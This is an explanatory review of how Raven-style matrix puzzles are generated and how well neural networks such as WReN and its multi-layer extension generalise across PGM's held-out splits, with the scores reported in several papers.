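# Generalisation to unseen rules in Raven-style visual reasoning

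## How Raven-style problems are built and what can be new in a test

Raven's Progressive Matrices is a non-verbal reasoning test that the psychologist John C. Raven devised in 1936. Most items show a grid of figures with one missing, and the test-taker picks the figure that completes the pattern. Psychologists use the test to estimate general intelligence in people. AI researchers have since built computer-generated versions, some with more than a million puzzles, for neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following written instructions. A network may do well on these puzzles because it has learned rules that apply to other puzzles, or because it has picked up regularities specific to one collection. Researchers usually check which by testing the network on something that was missing from its training. The result is hard to interpret without knowing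 how the puzzles are made and exactly what was missing.

### What Raven's test measures

Raven developed the first version of the matrices while working with the geneticist Lionel Penrose on the causes of intellectual disability. *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Yang and Kunda, 2023) reports that the study had to cover parents and children of all ages, at home, at school and in noisy workplaces. Some of them could not read, so the items had to be understandable without words. Raven drew on the theory of Charles Spearman, with whom he had studied. Spearman had noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a single factor, g. He distinguished two components of g, eductive ability (making sense of confusing material) and reproductive ability (recalling and using what one has learned). Raven designed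 the matrices to measure eductive ability.

Psychologists giving the test may say which choice is correct on a practice item, but never why, because finding the pattern is the ability under test. *Challenging existing Raven's norms based on children attending government schools in India* describes the test's goal as measuring visuo-spatial reasoning without relying on prior knowledge, education or experience, though it also discusses culture and socio-economic status as influences on scores.

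*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) points out that people who prepare too much can spoil the measurement by learning tricks specific to the test, and that this danger is greater with neural networks, which can memorise a great deal. In informal trials of the paper's generated puzzles, people with a lot of practice could score above 80%, while newcomers often failed to answer all the questions.

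The original tests include 2×2 grids and single pictures with a piece cut out, both with six choices. AI research mostly uses the 3×3 format: eight figures in the grid, a blank at the bottom right, and eight choices. Each figure in the grid or among the choices is called a panel. Random guessing among eight choices gives 12.5% accuracy, the baseline for judging any score. This baseline is only meaningful if the choices alone contain no clues to the answer. RAVEN, one of the two best-known generated datasets, did not meet this condition in its original form.

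The instructions don't define a correct answer, and an inventive person could find some reason for choosing any of the eight options. Barrett and colleagues note that, in practice, the right answer tends to be the one with the simplest justification. In *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022) require that a minimal set of rules justify exactly one answer to each generated puzzle.

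### From rules to pictures

Raven's standard test has 60 items, far too few to train a network. People were mass-producing matrices for other reasons well before networks needed them. Yang and Kunda describe a 1986 project in which Hornke and Habon had university students make 648 puzzles from geometric shapes by following a fixed procedure. Later projects used software. The most important dataset here is Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), which Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2018 with 1.2 million training problems and 200,000 test problems.

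A PGM problem starts as a short symbolic description. The program chooses a relation type, which is the kind of rule that links panels; an object type, either shapes in the foreground or lines in the background; and an attribute for the rule to govern. The attributes are size, type, colour (in fact a shade of grey), position and number. One relation type applied to one attribute of one object type makes a triple, such as (progression, shape, colour). The rest goes as follows:

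1. Sample between one and four triples, and decide for each whether it runs along rows or down columns.
2. Choose values that obey each triple. Greys and sizes come in ten steps, for instance, and there are seven kinds of shape.
3. Fill in the attributes that no triple governs. They either stay the same across the grid or vary at random as distraction, provided that the variation does not create another rule by accident.
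4. Draw the panels.

The same triple can therefore produce a huge number of different-looking puzzles. Adding triples makes a puzzle more intricate. For example, one problem in the PGM paper combines a progression in the number of shapes, an AND on the type of line and a consistent union on the colour of shapes.

### The five relation types

PGM's relation types go back to a catalogue of rules in Raven's test that Carpenter, Just and Shell published in 1990. According to Yang and Kunda's account of that catalogue, PGM uses essentially the same rules and adds the logical relation AND.

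In a progression, the value increases from panel to panel, for example from two shapes to three to four. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, also allow decreasing sequences and steps of two. They count "constant" (the same value in all three panels) as a separate relation, whereas PGM does not.

The AND, OR and XOR rules treat each panel as a set of values and compute the third panel's set from the first two. If the first panel holds a circle and a square, and the second a square and a star, then the third holds only the square under AND, all three shapes under OR, and the circle and star under XOR.

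- AND keeps what both panels share, so the third panel holds a square.
- OR keeps everything that appears in either, so the third panel holds a circle, a square and a star.
- XOR keeps what appears in exactly one of them, so the third panel holds a circle and a star.

Consistent union means the three panels in each row take their values from one common set, in any order. If the first row runs square, circle, triangle and the second runs circle, triangle, square, then a third row that starts triangle, square must end with a circle. In other datasets, this rule is called "distribution of three" or "distribute three".

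Raven-style problems can be built without pictures. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) uses digits for the same kinds of rule. In its XOR example, a row has 6 and 4 in the first cell, 6 and 1 in the second, and 4 and 1 in the third. The third cell leaves out the 6 because both of the first two cells contain it. The last row has 4 and 1, then 1 and 3, so the missing cell is 4 and 3.

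The relation types also differ in how many panels a solver has to consider together, which matters for networks that compare panels in pairs. In Barrett and colleagues' classification, each panel in a progression follows from the one before, while the logical relations need two panels to produce a third. Two panels can sometimes show that a row breaks an AND rule, as when the third panel contains a star and the first does not, but they can never show that a row breaks an XOR rule, because some version of the remaining panel would always satisfy it.

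### One problem from rule to answer

Take the triple (AND, shape, position), running along rows. Shapes in PGM can occupy nine places within a panel; number them 1 to 9, left to right and top to bottom. The program might choose these occupied places:

| Row | First panel | Second panel | Third panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 2, 5 | 2, 5, 9 | 2, 5 |
| Middle | 3, 4, 7, 8 | 4, 6, 7 | 4, 7 |
| Bottom | 1, 5, 6, 9 | 5, 8, 9 | ? |

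It then picks the kinds of shape, their greys and the background lines at random.

A solver has to notice that the rule depends on the shapes' positions and that the greys and the lines are irrelevant. The rule is not a falling count, because although the middle row has four shapes, then three, then two, the top row has three, three, two. In the top row, the third panel has shapes at places 2 and 5, exactly the places that the first two panels share, which fits AND. OR would have put shapes at 1, 2, 5 and 9, and XOR at 1 and 9. The middle row confirms AND. In the bottom row the first two panels share places 5 and 9, so the answer is the choice with shapes there and nowhere else, whatever their kind or colour. The choice with shapes at 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9 wrongly applies OR, and the one with shapes at 1, 6 and 8 wrongly applies XOR.

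*Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks* (Jahrens and Martinetz, 2020) shows a real PGM problem built on this triple, with shape types, colours and background lines as distractors.

### Why there are 29 triples

Five relation types, two object types and five attributes would give 50 triples if every combination worked. Many do not. Barrett and colleagues list the permitted ones in an appendix:

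| Object and attribute | Permitted relation types | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| Shape size | all five | 5 |
| Shape colour | all five | 5 |
| Shape number | progression, consistent union | 2 |
| Shape position | AND, OR, XOR | 3 |
| Shape type | all five | 5 |
| Line colour | all five | 5 |
| Line type | AND, OR, XOR, consistent union | 4 |
| Total | | 29 |

For lines, rules can govern only colour and type. Barrett and colleagues exclude progressions on line type because a diamond does not obviously come after a vertical line. The number and position of shapes constrain each other, since an XOR on positions also changes how many shapes there are. These two attributes therefore get different relation types, and no problem has rules on both.

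The list is consistent with the 400 viable pairs that Barrett and colleagues report. Twenty-nine triples make 29 × 28 / 2 = 406 pairs. Six of these are forbidden because they combine one of the two number triples with one of the three position triples, which leaves 400.

### A scale of novelty

Because every problem has a known symbolic description, researchers can control what a network meets in training. A division of problems into training and test sets is a split, and material is held-out when researchers deliberately keep it for the test. Six kinds of novelty are worth separating, from the least new to the most:

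1. New drawings of known rules. Training and test both contain progressions in shape size, but the pictures differ.
2. New attribute values. The network trains on the lower half of the grey scale and meets the upper half in the test.
3. New objects. It learns a relation on some figures and has to apply it to figures it has never seen. Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026), in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, include a task of this kind.
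4. New combinations of known triples. Progression on shape number and XOR on line type both occur in training, but never in the same problem.
5. A known relation on a new attribute. Training has progressions in number and size, and the test has progressions in colour.
6. A relational pattern never seen. Training contains no XOR on anything, and the test depends on XOR.

The order reflects how much of the rule is new, not how difficult the problems are. Eren and colleagues note that models that are nearly perfect on familiar PGM problems fall to near chance both on values outside the trained range and on held-out attributes.

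A test of a known relation on a new attribute can be milder or harsher. In the milder form, the network has seen other rules on that attribute in training, such as OR on shape colour, but not progression on shape colour. In the harsher form, no training rule governs shape colour. The shapes in the training pictures still have colours, but the network didn't need them to solve the problems, and ignoring them helped when colour served as a distraction.

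Whether a rule counts as "never seen" can also depend on how the solver represents the rules it has learned. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026), which is not about matrices, uses the term "task extrapolation" only for cases where the structure that defines the task lies outside the training range, not for cases that recombine familiar inputs. Yet its method recasts such a task as a new combination. XOR can be treated the same way, because it is OR with the AND part removed. It is a new combination of old parts for a solver that has learned OR, AND and how to take one set away from another, but it is entirely new for a solver that stores each relation type as a separate template.

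### Three meanings of "unseen rule"

"Rule" can mean everything that governs a problem, a single triple, or a relation type. An "unseen rule" can therefore be a new combination of known triples, a known relation applied to a new attribute, or a relational pattern that has never been seen. These are very different achievements, but the literature does not distinguish between them.

Shang and colleagues define a rule as a relation applied to an attribute. They hold out five of 40 such rules, and each relation appears at most once among the five, so a network tested on "constant shape" may have trained on "constant number" and "OR shape". Their "unseen rules" are therefore known relations applied to attributes they were not paired with in training. *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning* (Park, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) holds out combinations of attribute and relation in much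 the same way, in an analogy task adapted partly from PGM, but calls these puzzles "hard". Małkiński and Mańdziuk write that PGM's test matrices follow "relations not seen in the train and validation sets". However, none of PGM's eight splits is defined by withholding a whole relation type, which would be the top of the scale, and one split allows exactly the same triples in training and test.

Test results are also harder to interpret when problems mix new and familiar rules. When PGM holds out triples, each test problem contains at least one of them, but it may contain familiar triples too. Shang and colleagues object that a network can then rely on the rules it knows. For example, if a familiar rule eliminates four of the eight choices, guessing among the rest gives 25%, twice the chance level, with no grasp of the new rule. Their own puzzles have one rule per row and only two choices,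 so the chance level is 50%.

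## PGM: eight ways of separating training from test

Barrett and colleagues built PGM to test transfer as well as skill, and they divided its problems into training and test sets in eight ways. There are also 20,000 validation problems, which obey the same restrictions as the training problems but which the network does not learn from. The researchers used them to choose settings and to decide when to stop training. The validation score also serves as a baseline for the test score. A network that gets 63% on validation and 19% on the test can solve new problems of the kinds it trained on, but loses most of that ability when the rules change.

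### The eight splits

| Split | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Any permitted triples | The same triples, new drawings |
| Interpolation | Every second step on the colour and size scales | The steps in between |
| Extrapolation | Lower half of the colour and size scales | Upper half |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 16 of the 20 possible pairs of attributes | The other 4 pairs |
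| Held-out triple pairs | 360 of the 400 possible pairs of triples | At least one of the other 40 |
| Held-out triples | 22 of the 29 triples | At least one of the other 7 |
| Held-out line-type | No rule on line type | At least one rule on line type |
| Held-out shape-colour | No rule on shape colour | At least one rule on shape colour |

Interpolation and extrapolation keep all the rules and change only the values. If the ten greys are numbered from 1 to 10, the network in interpolation trains on the even greys and is tested on the odd ones. In extrapolation it trains on greys 1 to 5, so it might train on the progression 1, 2, 3 and be tested on 7, 8, 9. Every problem in these two splits has a rule on colour or size, so the new values always matter to the answer.

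The two splits that hold out pairs test whether a network can put familiar rules together in new ways. Suppose that progression on shape size and XOR on line type are a held-out triple pair. Training contains both, but never in the same problem. It may still contain progression on shape size together with OR on line type, which is a close neighbour. Holding out a pair of attributes removes the neighbours too. If shape size and line type are the held-out pair, then no training problem has a rule on each of them, whatever the relation types. Five relation types can govern shape size and four can govern line type, so this one attribute pair covers 20 pairs of triples. (The paper's definition of this split is ambiguously worded, but its discussion of the results treats the test problems as new combinations of familiar triples, which fits this reading.)

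"Attribute" here means an attribute of one object type, so shape colour and line colour count separately. That gives seven attributes and 21 pairs, or 20 without the banned pair of number and position. Barrett and colleagues chose the held-out triples at random, on condition that each attribute appeared exactly once, so there are seven triples and each attribute loses one of its relation types.

Each of the last two splits removes every rule for one attribute from training, which means four triples for line type and five for shape colour. These splits are harsher tests of whether a model can apply a known relation to a new attribute.

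No split is designed to withhold a whole relation type, so even a perfect score on all eight would not show that a network can work out a relation type it has never trained on. The seven held-out triples could by chance have included every triple of some relation type, but if they were drawn uniformly at random, the probability was only about 1 in 700.

### How WReN scores an answer

The Wild Relation Network (WReN) did best on PGM. Barrett and colleagues named it after Mary Wild, who helped her husband, John Raven, develop the matrices. It adapts a design that Santoro, Raposo and colleagues had introduced the year before in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (2017).

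The Relation Network learns one function for comparing two objects and applies it to every pair. An ordinary network that takes in all the objects at once has to learn the comparison separately for each pair, which means 81 times for nine panels. Sharing one function also makes it harder for the network to fit quirks of a particular pair, because the function has to work for all of them.

There was good evidence that this worked. On CLEVR, a set of questions about pictures of simple 3D objects, Santoro and colleagues' Relation Network scored 95.5%, against 92.6% for people and 68.5% for the best network in the original CLEVR paper. Santoro's team also tuned that network themselves and got 76.6%, which is the fairer comparison. On questions that ask whether two objects share a property, the Relation Network scored 97.1%.

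WReN applies the same idea to a matrix problem as follows:

1. A small convolutional network, the standard kind for images, processes each panel on its own. The result, plus a tag for the panel's place in the grid, becomes an embedding of 256 numbers.
2. WReN takes one answer choice, call it choice k, and puts its embedding c_k together with the eight from the grid, x_1 to x_8. These nine embeddings form the set X_k.
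3. A function g takes two of the nine embeddings and computes a list of numbers from them. WReN applies g to every pair.
4. It adds up all the results.
5. A second function, f, turns the sum into a single score for choice k.
6. WReN repeats this for all eight choices and picks the one with the highest score.

As a formula:

s_k = f( Σ g(y, z) ), summed over all pairs y, z in X_k = {x_1, …, x_8, c_k}

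Both f and g are small neural networks that train together with the convolutional network. The training signal is which of the eight choices was correct.

The position tags are essential because a sum is the same in any order. Without them, the network could not distinguish a row with two, three and four shapes from a row with four, two and three.

Taken literally, the formula covers 81 ordered pairs, including each panel paired with itself. Of these, 64 involve only the grid and contribute the same amount whichever choice WReN is scoring. The other 17 involve the answer choice, so all differences between the eight scores come from them. WReN scores each choice by how well it fits the grid and never compares it with the other choices. Only f can detect a relation that takes three panels to establish, and f receives only the sum of the pairwise results.

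Barrett and colleagues thought the structure suited the task because g can represent relations between panels, and f can combine relations within the grid with relations between the grid and the choice. Because the same functions score every choice, what the network learns from one choice also carries over to the others.

PGM makes the task easier for the Relation Network, though, because each panel arrives as a separate image and the network does not have to find the things it should compare. Piater, Stabinger and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts*, argue that this helps Relation Networks in particular and makes it hard to judge how they would do on real scenes. The design also does not force g to compare the panels, since g receives both embeddings in full and can pass on details of either one. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023),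 in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, see this as encouraging the network to learn shortcuts.

### Scores on familiar kinds of problem

On the neutral split, the networks scored:

| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| WReN | 62.6% |
| Wild-ResNet | 48.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 42.0% |
| LSTM | 35.8% |
| CNN | 33.0% |
| Context-blind ResNet | 22.4% |

The CNN is a plain four-layer convolutional network, and ResNet-50 is a much deeper one that was a standard choice for classifying photographs. Both process all 16 panels at once. The LSTM, a network for sequences, processes them one after another. Wild-ResNet scores each answer choice separately, as WReN does, but has no function for comparing pairs of panels.

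That makes Wild-ResNet a useful control. Scoring the choices separately raises accuracy by about 6 points (from 42.0% to 48.0%), and WReN scores another 14.6 points higher. The pairwise comparison probably accounts for much of the second gain, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

The plain CNN's score was surprising because, as Piater and colleagues point out, a simple convolutional network had reached 97% on earlier puzzles by Hoshen and Werman, in which the solver continues a sequence of changing images. Piater and colleagues suspect that the earlier puzzles were too uniform or contained statistical clues to the answer.

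In PGM, too, the answer choices alone give some clues to the correct answer. The context-blind ResNet, which saw only the eight choices, scored 22.4%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. On single-triple problems with an OR rule, it reached 30.1%. This leak is far too small to explain WReN's 62.6%.

WReN's accuracy also varied widely between problems. Among those with a single triple, it solved 80.1% when the rule governed number but only 26.4% when it governed size. It did much better on rules about lines than on rules about shapes (78.3% against 46.2%). Of the relation types, OR was the easiest at 64.7% and XOR the hardest at 53.2%. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network had trouble with fine differences in size, whereas a missing line or an extra shape is easy to detect. If so, many of its errors came from misperceiving the panels rather than from failing to infer the rule.

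Removing the irrelevant variation from the pictures also raised accuracy from 62.6% to 78.3%. Accuracy fell with more rules, from 68.5% with one triple to 51.1% with two and 44.5% with three, but rose again to 48.4% with four, presumably because each extra rule is also extra evidence about the answer.

Jahrens and Martinetz later raised the score from 62.6% to 98% with an extended Relation Network, but their model generalised no better.

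### What carried over to new problems

The next table gives WReN's scores on all eight splits, with the context-blind network's test scores for comparison.

| Split | WReN, validation | WReN, test | Context-blind, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63.0% | 62.6% | 22.4% |
| Interpolation | 79.0% | 64.4% | 18.4% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 46.7% | 27.2% | 12.7% |
| Held-out triple pairs | 63.9% | 41.9% | 15.0% |
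| Held-out triples | 63.4% | 19.0% | 11.6% |
| Held-out line-type | 59.5% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Held-out shape-colour | 59.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Extrapolation | 69.3% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Barrett and colleagues warn against using WReN's test scores to rank the kinds of transfer, because absolute scores cannot be compared across splits. The test problems in each split concentrate on whatever that split holds out, so some test sets may be harder than others. Training also differs, since interpolation and extrapolation use half as many colours and sizes, which makes the familiar problems easier and helps to explain the high validation scores.

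They rank the splits by the drop from validation to test instead. This is better but does not remove the problem, because the test problems in a split may also be harder than its validation problems. The 40 held-out triple pairs are a random tenth of all the pairs, so they are unlikely to differ much in difficulty from the rest. The four held-out attribute pairs are more likely to be unusually hard by chance, because there are so few of them.

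WReN showed no sign of getting anything useful from the grid when line type or shape colour was held out. With line type held out, it scored 14.4%, the same as a context-blind network that never received the grid. With shape colour held out, both networks scored 12.5%, which is chance. The difficulty of the two attributes can't explain these scores, because on the neutral split WReN did better on line rules than on shape rules and solved 61.0% of single-triple problems about type.

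The drop in points also favours splits where the network's validation score was low to begin with. An alternative is to subtract the 12.5% expected from guessing from both scores, then calculate how much of the remaining validation score the network keeps on the test. It keeps 78% on interpolation, 57% on held-out triple pairs and 43% on held-out attribute pairs. This reverses the order of the two pair splits in the original ranking and fits the fact that attribute pairs are the stricter test. The share then falls sharply, to 13% for held-out triples, 8% for extrapolation and almost zero for the two held-out attributes.

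WReN could partly recombine rules it had already learned. Barrett and colleagues conclude that it had not just memorised each combination of triples as a separate structure, and the result on triple pairs supports them. But a solver that handled each rule independently would do equally well whichever other rule was in the problem. WReN scored 22 points lower when familiar rules appeared in new combinations, so its ability to apply a rule still depended on the combinations in which it had trained.

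The 19.0% on held-out triples is harder to interpret. It is well above the context-blind network's 11.6%, so the grid helped. However, Shang and colleagues' objection about familiar triples in the test problems applies here, so the score could reflect a little understanding of the new triples or none.

### Training on explanations

Barrett and colleagues then tried to improve transfer by labelling each training problem with a symbolic explanation as well as the correct choice, and training the network to predict both.

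The explanation is a string of twelve zeros and ones. The first two digits stand for shape and line, the next five for colour, number, position, size and type, and the last five for progression, XOR, OR, AND and consistent union. A 1 means that the item occurs in one of the problem's rules. Progression on shape colour is 101000010000, and progression on shape number is 100100010000. If a problem has both rules, its string has a 1 wherever either rule's string does, which gives 101100010000.

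The training objective adds the error on this string to the error on the answer, with a weight called β:

total error = answer error + β × explanation error

The results above come from WReN trained with β set to 0, so the explanations had no effect. For the comparison, the researchers set β to 10. The network receives no explanations during the test.

These explanations do not specify which relation goes with which attribute. A problem with OR on shape colour and XOR on line type has the same string as one with XOR on shape colour and OR on line type. The labels train the network to recognise which relations and attributes a problem contains, but it has to work out the pairing from the pictures.

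| Split | Validation with explanations | Test with explanations | Change in test score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 77.2% | 76.9% | +14.3 |
| Interpolation | 92.3% | 67.4% | +3.0 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 73.4% | 51.7% | +24.5 |
| Held-out triple pairs | 74.5% | 56.3% | +14.4 |
| Held-out triples | 80.0% | 20.1% | +1.1 |
| Held-out line-type | 78.1% | 16.4% | +2.0 |
| Held-out shape-colour | 85.2% | 13.0% | +0.5 |
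| Extrapolation | 93.6% | 15.5% | −1.7 |

Explanations helped a great deal with new combinations of known triples. Accuracy rose from 27.2% to 51.7% on attribute pairs and from 41.9% to 56.3% on triple pairs. Explanations made almost no difference when the triple, the attribute or the range of values was new.

Explanations improved WReN's scores on familiar triples and values, but the improvement did not extend to new ones. On the extrapolation split, the network with explanations solved 93.6% of validation problems, up from 69.3%, while its test score fell slightly. On held-out triples, its validation score rose by almost 17 points and its test score by one. This suggests that WReN did not fail the harder splits simply because it had learned the familiar rules poorly.

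Barrett and colleagues attribute the gains to pressure on the network to represent a problem so that it can read off the parts as discrete symbols. Parts that it represents separately should be easier to recombine. This explanation is plausible and matches where the gains occurred, but in its general form it is still a hypothesis. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) suggests that explicit representations of rules and relations could help systems with unfamiliar combinations of familiar elements, and calls for research on when they do.

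WReN also chose the right panel 87.4% of the time when it predicted the whole explanation string correctly, compared with 34.8% when the string contained a mistake. The gap was largest for the relation type (86.8% when correct, 32.1% when wrong) and smaller for the attribute (79.5% and 49.0%). This doesn't prove that WReN used the explanation to find the answer, because a hard problem could make it get both wrong.

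Other experiments also found that labels of this kind help. On matrix puzzles that Teney and colleagues made from photographs, they added between 3 and 7 points, depending on the network, according to Piater and colleagues. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes simulated agents trained by reward to find the odd one out among four objects in a room. Agents that also learned to predict verbal explanations succeeded over 90% of the time, while those trained without explanations hardly beat chance in the 3D version of the task.

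One of their experiments tested the effect of explanations when training is ambiguous. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could rely on any of the three. In the test, a different object was unique in each respect. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour. Agents whose explanations had mentioned only one property chose by that property in more than 85% of cases, even though the reward was the same for all agents. The explanations steered agents towards one of several features already present in training, which is very different from supplying a feature that training lacked. The PGM results are consistent with this distinction.

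### Interpreting the failures

Barrett and colleagues concluded, with qualifications, that neural networks can learn abstract reasoning. WReN learned to detect progressions and logical relations from raw pixels and apply them to new pictures. But it learned from an enormous number of examples built from only a handful of relations and a fixed set of values, and the researchers thought it very unlikely that it solved the problems the way successful human solvers do.

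They do not attribute all the failures to reasoning. Extrapolation problems have the same abstract structure as interpolation problems, which WReN handled fairly well, so the network may fail at extrapolation because it cannot perceive greys and sizes outside its experience. If the convolutional network produces a useless embedding for an unfamiliar grey, understanding progressions won't help. The scores cannot confirm this explanation, because a network that perceived the greys well but had learned progressions as a list of particular values would also fail.

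Perception could also partly explain the difficulty with shape colour. When no training rule depends on the colour of shapes, training does not push the network to preserve it in the embeddings, so the information may be lost before g compares them. If so, the split tests whether the network retains colour as well as whether it can infer rules about it.

The same five researchers soon produced evidence that the training problems matter a lot. In *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* (Hill, Santoro and colleagues, 2019), they used a simpler task with similar pictures. Three panels show a relation on one attribute, such as a progression in the number of shapes. The network must then complete a second sequence with the same relation, often on another attribute. It picks from four choices, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

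They compared two ways of making the wrong answers. In normal training, the wrong answers had random values of the correct attribute. In the contrasting version, every wrong answer completed the second sequence according to a relation other than the one in the first. The network then had to work out the relation in the first sequence, which it could succeed without doing when the wrong answers were random. A network that never received the first sequence learned to solve 97% of the normal problems but only 32% of the contrasting ones.

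Hill and colleagues held out line type and shape colour, the two attributes on which WReN had failed. A small recurrent network trained with contrasting wrong answers scored about 80% on the hardest test questions, and one trained with random wrong answers scored about 60%. In a separate test with familiar attributes in new pairings, changing the wrong answers raised WReN's accuracy from 72% to 95%, a bigger difference than that between WReN and any other network trained the same way. Values outside the training range remained difficult. Training with both kinds of wrong answer raised accuracy there from 43% to 62% on questions with contrasting answers, but hardly changed it on the others.

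This makes it risky to conclude from WReN's 12.5% that networks of this kind cannot apply a known relation to a new attribute, since a fairly ordinary network could do something close to that with different wrong answers in training. It does not overturn the PGM results, because the analogy problems have only one relation each and fewer choices, and they show the relation before the network has to apply it.

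Barrett and colleagues see the held-out attributes as a crucial point of difference between models and people. Someone who can apply XOR to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes. They add that people have limits too, since someone who has mastered XOR on colours might well be unsure what it means for the sizes of a set of shapes. If everyone could extend rules without effort, Raven's test would not distinguish between people as well as it does.

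Research on human test-takers partly supports this. *Working memory capacity and fluid abilities* (Little, Lewandowsky and Craig, 2014) describes a study by Wiley and colleagues of the 36-item advanced version of Raven's test. Success was most closely related to working memory on items that introduced new rules or new combinations of rules, which suggests that people also find novelty demanding. Little and colleagues describe the study's data as noisy and dispute another of its findings, that an item's difficulty does not affect this relationship.

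People also learn less from item to item than one might expect. Lozano, Embretson and Revuelta (2025), in *An Analysis of Individual Differences in Within-Test Practice Effects in Progressive Matrices*, analysed the answers of 765 military recruits to 34 matrices. Progressions became easier with practice. Rules that add or subtract figures, which are close to OR and AND, became easier for only 19% of the recruits. The rule that corresponds to XOR became harder during the test, perhaps because people got tired or lost interest.

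These results don't show how people would do on PGM's splits. Barrett and colleagues deliberately gave no human baseline, because people take matrix tests without prior training, while the networks had trained on a huge set of problems chosen to include some rules and leave out others. A person who learned XOR on lines could very likely apply it to shapes, but that claim rests on common sense rather than measurement.

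## Solving PGM at 98% without better transfer

WReN got more than a third of the neutral test problems wrong, so it may have failed on new kinds of problem partly because it hadn't learned to solve familiar ones well. A network that solves familiar problems almost perfectly is a better test of this. Jahrens and Martinetz built one in 2020 by modifying WReN while keeping its basic design. They used no explanation labels and raised neutral accuracy from 62.6% to 98.0%.

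### Four changes to WReN

Jahrens and Martinetz changed the number of relational layers, the way grey levels enter the network, the regularisation (the method that discourages a network from memorising its training examples), and the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training). The table gives the scores for the main combinations. The first row is the original WReN, which uses dropout, and all the others use L2 regularisation. The colour and XOR columns cover only problems with a single triple.

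| Relational layers | Magnitude encoding | Optimiser | All problems | Colour | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (WReN) | no | Adam | 62.6% | 58.9% | 53.2% |
| 1 | no | Adam | 82.3% | 72.0% | 69.2% |
| 3 | no | Adam | 84.3% | 71.8% | 78.1% |
| 3 | yes | Adam | 96.4% | 93.8% | 89.6% |
| 1 | no | LAMB | 94.1% | 91.8% | 81.5% |
| 1 | yes | LAMB | 92.2% | 86.8% | 78.3% |
| 3 | no | LAMB | 88.6% | 73.6% | 89.0% |
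| 3 | yes | LAMB | 98.0% | 96.7% | 93.9% |

Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step. L2 regularisation instead keeps the weights small by adding a penalty to the training error, proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Replacing dropout with L2 regularisation alone raised WReN's accuracy by almost 20 points, to 82.3%, without altering how the network compares panels. The gain was especially large on size, WReN's weakest attribute, where accuracy on single-triple problems rose from 26.4% to 77.7%. Because the layers were the same, WReN's design was not what had stopped it from telling sizes apart.

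The extra relational layers address the limits of comparing panels in pairs. Jahrens and Martinetz (2018), in *Multi-layer Relation Networks*, had introduced them for questions about short texts. Instead of adding all the pairwise results into one sum, the multi-layer version keeps a separate sum for each object, and then compares those sums in pairs:

u_i = Σ_j g(x_i, x_j)

score = f( Σ h(u_i, u_k) ), summed over all pairs i, k

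Here x_i is the embedding of panel i, and u_i is a new description of that panel that includes how it relates to the other eight. A second function, h, compares the new descriptions. For example, suppose the first panel of an XOR row holds a circle and a square, and the second holds a square and a star. After the first layer, the description of the first panel can include the fact that it shares the square with the second. The next layer can compare that description with the third panel, so the comparison covers all three panels. Applying a function to every ordered set of three panels would also allow this comparison, but nine panels would require 729 evaluations, compared with 81 for each layer of pairs.

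On the text questions, a second layer raised accuracy from 81.3% to 99.8% where the answer depended on two sentences, and from 90.5% to 99.3% where it depended on three. On PGM, going from one layer to three added only 2 points overall, but 9 points on XOR. The XOR gain also appears with the other optimiser, with or without magnitude encoding, so the extra layers probably caused it.

Colour problems stayed at about 72%, however many layers the network had. Jahrens and Martinetz suspected that the grey levels were getting lost before the comparison stage, because the convolutional network processes each panel alone and has no way of knowing which details will matter later. Their remedy, magnitude encoding, replaces the single brightness value of each pixel with a list of d numbers. If x is the brightness, scaled to run from −1 to 1, then the number at place j in the list is

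exp( −(x − c_j)² / 2σ² ), where c_j = 2j/(d − 1) − 1 and j runs from 0 to d − 1

Each place in the list has its own centre brightness, c_j. The number in that place is highest when the pixel's brightness equals c_j and falls off along a Gaussian bell curve as the two move apart. Jahrens and Martinetz used 20 places and set σ, the width of the curve, to 0.28. With only five places, a pixel of brightness 0 would become roughly (0.00, 0.20, 1.00, 0.20, 0.00), and one of brightness 0.1 would become (0.00, 0.10, 0.94, 0.36, 0.01). A small change in grey therefore clearly changes several inputs. Ten places worked less well than 20, and using more than 20 did not help. In the three-layer network, magnitude encoding raised accuracy on colour from 71.8% to 93.8% and overall accuracy from 84.3% to 96.4%.

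The last change was the optimiser. Adam, which Barrett and colleagues had used, adapts the size of the step for each weight. LAMB, which You, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning*, designed for training on very large batches of examples, starts from Adam's step and rescales it layer by layer:

new w = w − η × (‖w‖ / ‖u‖) × u

In this simplified form, w stands for the weights of one layer, u for Adam's proposed step (plus a term that shrinks the weights), ‖ ‖ for the size of a list of numbers, and η for the learning rate. Every layer therefore changes by the same proportion of its size. Jahrens and Martinetz tried LAMB because the signals in different relational layers differed by several orders of magnitude. It raised the three-layer network's accuracy from 96.4% to 98.0%, and its accuracy on XOR from 89.6% to 93.9%.

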